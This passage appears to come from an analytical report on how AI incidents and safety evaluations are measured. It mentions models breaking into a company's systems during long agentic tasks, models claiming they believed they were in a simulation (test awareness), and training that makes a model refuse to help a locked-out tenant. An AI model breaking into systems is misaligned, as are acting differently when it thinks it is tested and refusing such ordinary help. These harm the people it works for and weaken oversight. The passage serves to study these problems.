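Developers also choose what to publish, and they can misread their own evidence. In July 2026, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. By September it had decided it shouldn't have relied on what the models said they believed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that test awareness is more common than the company thinks.

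Incident reports are also a biased sample of the effects of training. Somebody may write a report when a model breaks into a company's systems, but nobody writes one when training prevents a break-in or makes a model refuse to help a locked-out tenant. Counting incidents therefore can't show whether a developer is doing too much safety training or too little.

Comparisons over time are difficult because the tests change. Anthropic added its break-in scenarios only after the incidents, so to get a trend it has to test older models on them, as it has done for several. The results also depend on how the automated auditor works, and Anthropic doesn't rely on them for a precise ranking of the models. Williams and colleagues avoid part of the problem by using the same graders before and after release.

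Outsiders have even less evidence. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence often depends on private conversations that only the developers hold. Williams and colleagues found that replaying public chats instead gave weaker but still useful forecasts. However, their method generates only the next response in a conversation. Simulating ordinary chat this way would be unlikely to reveal failures like those in Anthropic's four incidents, in which the models worked for between 10 and 34 hours.
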